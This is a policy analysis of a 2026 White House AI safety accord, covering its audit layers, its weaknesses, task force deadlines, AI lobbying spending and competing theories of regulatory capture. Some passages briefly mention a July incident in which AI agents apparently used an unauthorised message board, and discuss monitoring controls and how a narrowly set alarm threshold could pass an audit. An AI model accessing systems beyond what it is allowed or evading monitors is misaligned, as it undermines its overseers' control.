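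Ferguson was arguing about the companies' motives. He cited no document in which a company discussed shutting out rivals, and the companies he had in mind were not making a joint request. His suspicion is still a reasonable default, because any established company would benefit from a law that burdens newcomers combined with a licence to cooperate. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint, writing that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. Cohere competes with that group, so it has its own reasons to oppose a waiver.

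An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs in an industry-wide inquiry. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. It therefore can't have been a reaction to that disclosure or to the September campaign. According to Crowell & Moring, the Securities and Exchange Commission, state attorneys general and congressional committees were also investigating AI companies more aggressively.

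Members of Congress showed little enthusiasm for the waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and regulators asked whether it would strengthen the largest companies. Legislation to make safety reviews compulsory had not become law. Crowell & Moring reported in late October that Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act, which would set requirements for internal risk management, corporate governance and independent third-party evaluation.

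### The signing at the White House

On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He then had lunch with the industry's leaders and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. According to NDTV Profit, the six were Amodei, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

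Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, also attended, although neither company signed. The Associated Press's account, published in Business Standard as *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), names three other guests: Vice President Vance, the treasury secretary and the speaker of the House. It mentions nobody from a trade union, a rights group or a consumer body.

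Of the executives who came, Amodei, Altman and Musk had asked for slower AI development, while Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products. The accord opens with the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to Huang and Zuckerberg's position. Nobody has published a drafting history, so the resemblance doesn't show that either of them wrote it.

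Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He said government regulation already existed "automatically", through the Justice Department and the FBI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

### What the accord contains

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. It describes four layers of controls and audits:

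1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
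4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause about hacking obviously responds to that summer's incidents, some of which happened at companies that signed the accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The four layers do not include job losses, discrimination or privacy.

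The signatories wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can prove such a statement false. The article is by a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The word "will" appears only near the end of the accord, so on this reading the companies' only firm promise is that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

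That reading is slightly too harsh. The signatories call the controls and audits critical in their last sentence and state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. This commits them to all four layers, but without a date or a minimum standard.

The phrase "as intended" is a less obvious weakness. Suppose a company sets its monitoring system to raise an alarm when more than 500 agents contact an outside website. An auditor who sends out 501 agents and sets off the alarm can report that the control operates as intended. The accord does not require the auditor to assess whether 500 is a sensible limit. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, made this objection in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

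The signatories' only concession on binding law was that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules less than three weeks earlier.

The companies' September requests were mostly stronger than the text they signed.

| Request in September | Who made it | What the accord provides |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | Amodei, with a matching pledge from Altman | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no terms of access |
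| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Amodei | Nothing |
| Common safety standards | Amodei | Regular meetings to establish standards and best practices |
| Mandatory national rules | OpenAI, and Amodei for embedded evaluators | A statement that law "may make sense" over time |
| A narrow antitrust waiver | Amodei | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Amodei | Nothing, though the United States and China had agreed on a separate incident channel the week before |

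The missing waiver also affects the one promise worded with "will". Crowell & Moring note that regular meetings between competitors to set standards could raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature may reassure the companies about the Justice Department, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

National Law Review lists further omissions. The accord does not define an independent auditor, specify testing methods, or require anyone to publish an audit. No federal agency supervises it, and it contains no penalties. It also doesn't state what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious danger. A company that releases a model and fixes the fault days later could argue that it has complied. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own threshold.

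### The CFIUS standard

CFIUS negotiates agreements in which companies accept conditions on a foreign investment. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official proposed the same standard for the accord.

The July attack is a fair test of whether the accord reduces the danger. Good internal monitoring might have caught the agents when they began using an unauthorised message board, so the first layer addresses the right problem. But each company decides how good its monitoring has to be, and the former official notes that the accord does not change the commercial incentive to keep testing frontier capabilities.

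The accord is strongest on verification, because an outside auditor will check each company's controls, which the Seoul commitments did not require. However, the auditor reports to the company's board, so customers, legislators and rival companies will have to rely on the company's account of the findings unless it publishes the report.

Monitoring means watching whether a company keeps complying after the first check. The text did not assign this job to anyone in government, though the administration's task force has since taken on part of it.

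Enforcement is the weakest point, since a company that ignores the accord breaks no law by doing so. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Few voluntary agreements could meet a standard as demanding as that of CFIUS. A company has to satisfy CFIUS to get its deal approved, but the White House had no approval to withhold from the six signatories. A law that required government approval would provide that leverage. The former official also saw promising ideas in the accord, and thought that other people would now have to create the conditions to make them work.

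### The case for the accord

The companies and the White House reached the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay and 11 weeks after the attack. California took more than a year to enact its law on frontier models, which passed as a second bill after the first was vetoed. If AI improves as fast as Amodei believes, the accord may have been worth more in September, even as a weak promise, than a strict law would be in 2028.

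The accord also brought in companies that did not want a slowdown. Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice and xAI had signed only one chapter, so their agreement to outside audits is a real change. Both companies will find it harder to tell Congress that compulsory audits are unworkable.

In support of this kind of rule, National Law Review argues more generally that technical requirements soon go out of date, whereas a duty to have controls, test them independently and report to the board can stay the same as the technology changes. Banks and listed companies already work under similar arrangements. A legislature could adopt the four layers and add the missing standards for auditors.

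A public promise may also have some legal force even when no law requires it. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertises independent audits but never commissions any might be doing so. A specific claim, such as "an independent auditor has tested our controls", would be easier to challenge than a stated belief about what companies should do. Only the FTC can enforce the federal law against such deception, so any case would also depend on Ferguson's commission.

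### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The main argument against the accord is that each company selects and pays the auditor who checks it. Financial auditors work under the same arrangement, but they have professional standards, licences and regulators. Senator Mark Warner was among the critics who doubted that self-policing would be enough.

The most detailed criticism came from the head of an auditing firm. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review. Another might define the task so narrowly that the auditor never examined the major risks, while customers took the favourable report as approval of the whole system. She wanted minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and outside checks on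 the auditors' own work. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but the loopholes she describes are in the text.

State law may close some of these gaps. According to Crowell & Moring, California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois now requires safety audits. A company that must hire a qualified auditor to comply with Illinois law has little reason to choose a less qualified one for the White House Accord.

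Embedded evaluators would see more than an auditor who visits once a year, because they could watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes his proposal look stronger than it is, because evaluators invited by a company don't answer to a public authority as bank supervisors do. That difference would shrink if a law required companies to admit evaluators, as Amodei wants.

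Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The American Conservative, which regards Amodei's plan as a scheme to form a cartel, reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If the figure is right, Anthropic will pay Accenture $200 million a year, 20 times the annual budget of the government's testing centre. That much money could pay for thorough work, but it would also give Accenture a strong incentive to keep the contract.

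### Amodei's second essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei credited the accord with advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, but outlined a federal law that would go much further. The law would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic voluntarily took some first steps towards these principles.

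Amodei still rejected a pause in AI development, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He set no threshold for that judgment and named no outside party to make it, so this promise is even less specific than the promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February.

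He heads one of the accord's six signatories, and within two months of its signing he asked for at least two things it lacks, a legal duty and a limit on speed.

### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office; and Ferguson. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

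Ferguson's appointment gives him two conflicting roles. His commission is investigating the AI companies, and his task force negotiates with them over how to carry out a voluntary accord. He could use what he learns in one role to ask better questions in the other. But if the task force wants to present the accord as a success, he has a reason not to accuse a signatory of breaking it.

Members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that these cover four central goals of the "nonbinding accord". CNA gives the White House's wording.

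| Deadline | Step | How firmly the companies promised it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

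These dates fix one of the accord's defects because the public can now tell when a company has missed a deadline. On 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor. The journalist will learn little about the quality of the audit from the name, since the December announcement did not set qualifications for auditors or require companies to publish their reports.

The steps are in an odd order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. An auditor could use the month to help write better standards, but it would then be judging its own work, the conflict of interest Desai warned about. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets.

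At the December meeting, members of the task force and the companies also repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may be correct, but some of the companies that repeated it may have made the discoveries themselves.

The task force's other job is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and civil society has a part in it. Trump told the task force to coordinate with "Consumers, Public Interest Groups, Religious Organizations, Critical Infrastructure Providers, and Super Intelligence Companies". Religious organisations had hardly featured in earlier negotiations, and the list does not name trade unions. Trump gave the task force 120 days, so the report would be due at the start of February 2027 if the period began with his announcement.

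Consumer and public interest groups have a much smaller role than the companies. They can tell the task force which risks they want in its report, but the accord gives them no say in choosing the auditors and no right to see the auditors' findings. The White House's account of the 3 December meeting lists only the administration and the six signatories, and those two parties set the deadlines.

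## Measured influence and the rival claims of capture

Almost every negotiation over AI since 2023 has drawn accusations of regulatory capture, meaning a bad policy outcome caused by industry influence. Few people have tried to measure that influence across many cases. Wei and colleagues asked experts how companies influence American policy, and Birhane and colleagues counted signs of influence in news reports. Lobbying disclosures show how much the companies spend in Washington.

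### What the experts said

Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with congressional staffers, one current and one former, and five were with researchers. The other ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Wei showed each of them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

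| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture (influence through universities and researchers) | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Agenda-setting can be subtle. One researcher said constant talk about text and image generators draws attention away from police and military uses of AI. The former staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. Another expert thought the impression of an industry consensus, often conveyed by trade associations, was "by far the biggest channel of influence". On academic capture, a researcher recalled asking a small group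 of critics of corporate influence, at an AI ethics conference, how many had ever had ties to DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One of the two reasoned that AI developers had no position to defend because they had not yet managed to commercialise their products. That reason no longer holds. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

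Most of the experts also did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues warn that premature accusations of capture can do damage. They cite a study of Boston, where talk of regulatory capture helped legitimise deregulating the ride-for-hire trade.

The table shows how many experts considered each channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted answers they would not have given unaided. The sample was small and not random, and the questions concerned only harmful influence. The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047 in California and before AI companies' investors and executives began financing large election campaigns, so the low figure for donations would probably be higher today.

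### What the news reports contained

Birhane and colleagues began with a group of seven experts who met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. They drew on these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco to build a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement, market influence, elusion of law, and influence on public discourse and knowledge. They then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles from two sources.

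The researchers drew 25 articles at random from 100 they had collected themselves. The other 75 came from a Google News search covering three periods: October 2023 to February 2024, around the Bletchley summit and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act; April to June 2024, around the Seoul summit; and January to March 2025, around the Paris summit. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the title, such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "regulat", which left 683. They reduced these to 181 by judging the titles, then sampled 75.

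Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for another 44, and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed the differences and dropped any label on which they could not agree. For example, one reader had labelled a partnership between Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, and they dropped that label.

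The final count was 249 instances, and the most common categories were influence on discourse and elusion of law. Among individual mechanisms, disregarding existing laws appeared in 17 articles and misinterpreting them in 14. In 49 articles, the readers also found arguments defending the companies' conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

The two sets of articles gave very different results.

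| | Collected by the researchers (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles with the revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the "red tape" argument | 28% | 11% |
| Articles with no capture mechanism | 0 | 11 |

Lobbying was 13 times as common in the articles the researchers collected as in the Reuters sample, partly because they collected articles about regulation and attempts to shape it. Reuters reporters also see little of what happens in private meetings, which may be why so few of their articles mention lobbying, although it came up in 13 of Wei's 17 interviews. A count of news articles reflects what reporters learned and chose to print, as well as what companies did.

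For this reason, and because Birhane and colleagues did not compare the mechanisms with any policy outcome, the figure of 249 can't show how much capture there is. They say that they did not try to quantify its extent, and that their results don't show whether the mechanisms caused particular regulatory outcomes. One of the researchers repeats the point about causation in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Yet the researchers also conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is a much stronger claim than a descriptive study can support.

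Some of the 27 mechanisms also fall outside the narrower definition of capture that Wei and colleagues use. A company that breaks a copyright law has harmed somebody, but it has not influenced the people who wrote the law and, if anything, failed to prevent it. The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist to help investigators decide which documents to request.

### What the companies spend in Washington

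American lobbyists must regularly report what they earn or spend and which subjects they raised. According to Sludge (2026), 3,570 federal lobbyists reported working on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all those registered. The count, from Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, includes work on data centres and autonomous vehicles, and treats a lobbyist who raised AI once the same as one who worked on nothing else.

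An analysis by the research group OpenSecrets, published by Truthout, found that 774 organisations had lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

The AI labs started lobbying late, but their spending has grown fast. OpenAI first lobbied in 2023, when it spent $260,000. In 2024 it spent $1.7 million, as much as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of strict rules, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). In the first half of 2026 OpenAI spent $2.22 million and Anthropic $3.53 million, Golem (2026) reported. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*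 (2026).

The latest figures cover July to September 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier. But Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) points out that the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Those make it hard to compare Nvidia with the other two, but they don't obviously explain why POGO's total is $1.7 million higher than the filings. Even the lower figure is more than half the annual funding of the government's AI testing centre.

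Meta still spent more than any of the three. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the quarter, barely more than the $5.8 million of a year earlier (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025). Meta also lobbies on privacy, trade and much else, so nobody can say how much of that money went to AI. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists for six technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

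The public can't tell from the subject of a meeting which side the company took. OpenAI reported discussing antitrust protection for companies that share information, but in September its chief lobbyist said he saw no need for a waiver. The company may have asked for protection anyway or explained why it didn't need it, and the filing's description fits both.

There is money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic outspends OpenAI and supported California's SB 53, and the election network that wants stronger safeguards says it spent more in 2026 than its rival reported. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Money also doesn't guarantee success, as the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted.

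### The claim that companies exaggerate danger to burden rivals

In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it made them money. To Andreessen, researchers worried about AI are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are company heads who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open models. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

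Their argument has five premises:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is small or speculative.
2. The leading companies talk it up anyway.
3. Frightened legislators respond with licences, tests and other duties.
4. These duties weigh more on start-ups and developers of open models than on the leaders.
5. The leaders want that result.

The best-known dispute over this claim began in October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing himself as both optimistic and afraid, and comparing AI systems to creatures that people don't fully understand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Clark called the attack perplexing. Amodei answered a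 week later that SB 53, which Anthropic had backed, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

Amodei's answer is convincing for SB 53, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups would have opposed the exemption. But his answer does not cover every state law that Sacks had in mind, and a company could still gain from rules that burden a rival of its own size. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study thought large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up.

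The claim fits foreign competitors better than start-ups. Anthropic has publicly supported export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese companies, and it lobbied on the subject in 2026. But many American officials want these controls for military reasons, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, loses business because of them.

Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's and LeCun's, because the accusations seem to serve the accusers' interests. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away open models. Self-interest doesn't make the accusations false, just as Anthropic's profits don't make its warnings false.

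A real catastrophe or near miss would be better evidence and would undermine the first premise. OpenAI's July accident weakened that premise somewhat, although it injured nobody. Evidence that the leaders consistently ask legislators to exempt small developers would count against the fifth premise. An internal message about using a safety rule to shut out a start-up would strongly support it, but no such message has become public.

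### The claim that companies steer governments towards weak rules

Birhane and colleagues make nearly the opposite accusation, as does the AI Now Institute, an American research group. Amba Kak, who co-directs AI Now, said in July 2026 that the companies' lobbying was "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support for the industry (Financial Times, cited in PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026).

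The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Companies have more money, access and technical information than anyone else in the debate.
2. They use these to present regulation as an enemy of innovation, and to offer their own policies as a substitute.
3. Governments go along because they want investment and depend on the companies' technology.
4. The resulting rules are therefore weaker than they would otherwise have been.
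5. The public is worse off as a result.

Plenty of evidence supports the first two premises, including the disclosures, the interviews and the draft laws that companies marked up in Brussels. The inference in the fourth is harder to support. If a government already wanted light rules to attract data centres, the companies' lobbying may have changed nothing. Birhane and colleagues partly accept this when they write of "government complicity". But officials who follow their own policy have not necessarily given in to anyone, which weakens the case for calling the outcome capture.

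Comparing governments is one way to test the fourth premise. If countries where the companies hardly lobby have AI rules just as weak as those of the United States, lobbying is probably not the main cause of the weakness. The comparison would have to allow for small countries that copy the laws of larger ones. Cases where companies fought a rule and lost also count against the claim, especially if the rule demands more than they already did voluntarily.

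The claim of capture becomes impossible to refute if its supporters treat a company's opposition to a law as resistance to regulation and its support as proof that the law is weak. Critics can avoid this by saying before the vote which provisions would make the law adequate. The civil society groups at Bletchley came close to doing so with their list of demands.

This claim and the previous one could both be true of the same company. A lab could seek a law that matches what it already does, which would add little work for the lab but a lot for a rival that does less.

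### The claim that the warnings are sincere and the expertise necessary

Clark and Amodei naturally reject both accusations. Their defence also has some support outside the industry. A policy analyst told Wei that some companies could be fully "on board with the idea" of putting public health and safety first. The defence rests on these steps:

1. The heads of the leading companies believe their own warnings.
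2. They have seen evidence about their models that outsiders lack.
3. Officials who don't have that evidence will write bad rules.
4. Companies should therefore have a large part in writing them.

The first step is more believable because independent scientists have given similar warnings and employees have resigned from well-paid jobs over the danger. The second and third steps are largely true of models that no outsider has tested.

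A company's knowledge is a reason for officials to question it closely and demand its test results, but not to let it choose the threshold for its own model. Courts likewise rely on expert witnesses without letting them decide the verdict. Sincerity doesn't remove a conflict of interest, because an honest executive may find it easy to believe that the safest policy is the one that lets the company keep selling. One think-tank leader told Wei that even genuine support for regulation can serve people with more selfish aims.

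OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause both count against the defence, though each company gave reasons that a sincere person could hold. A pattern of asking for strict laws in public and lobbying against them in private would be more damaging. Wei and colleagues report that this is common, but they don't show that every lab does it. A government team that found the same dangers without a company's help would weaken the defence's claim that company expertise is needed.

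### Safeguards against capture

Most of the proposed safeguards would be useful whichever accusation is true, because they give officials and the public other sources of information.

Hiring technical staff is the most direct remedy for a government that depends on companies for facts. Wei and colleagues suggest full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of the American testing centre, and one think-tank leader they interviewed favoured public investment in AI infrastructure. Companies already finance some posts for technical experts in government, so it matters who pays. The former staffer thought that this expertise at least makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. That may mean better laws, but it's hard to be sure when the industry has paid the adviser. Higher public salaries would help, as would stricter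 reviews of officials' next jobs by ethics offices that understand the AI industry.

Independent funding would do something similar for universities, think tanks and auditors. Researchers need computing power as well as grants, because a critic who needs a developer's permission to study its large model is not very independent. Funders outside the industry also have their own views. The lab behind the study of 100 articles receives money from foundations, two of which belong to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Relying on several unrelated funders is therefore probably safer than relying on one.

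Disclosing meetings is easy, but Wei's interviewees did not expect much from it. One from a European think tank thought it might be slightly effective, and another expert had attended dinners that went right up to the limits on gifts. The European registers at least let campaigners see who meets whom and how often. An American rule could go further by making companies disclose their position on each bill and any wording they propose. That would make it easy to see whether OpenAI wanted an antitrust waiver. Campaign Legal Center also wants rules that make it easier to trace political money to its source, though its main aim, an end to unlimited election spending, would require overturning Supreme Court decisions.

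Civil society groups need seats early in the process. A policy executive at a European think tank told Wei that the most important stage may come before a draft exists, because the first text fixes what the law looks like. The groups also need money, since one with two employees can't attend four working groups and read every draft. A public fund could pay them, but it would have to choose among groups that disagree about which risks matter. More consultation also takes time. Activism in other fields has had mixed results. Birhane and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion, and moderate evidence that it can influence voting. They also acknowledge that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often failed to counter corporate power.

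The best evidence for any of these safeguards concerns auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, much as the signatories of the White House Accord choose their auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013. In a randomly chosen group, each factory received an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

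Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeated measurements or the pay.

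The same design could work for AI companies. The six signatories could pay into a fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat one audit in five. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few firms can test a frontier model, and many of those have worked for the companies. Repeating a test of an AI model may also take weeks and require access to secret information, whereas a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney in an afternoon. Finally, the Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to measure against, while each AI company still sets its own limit under the accord.
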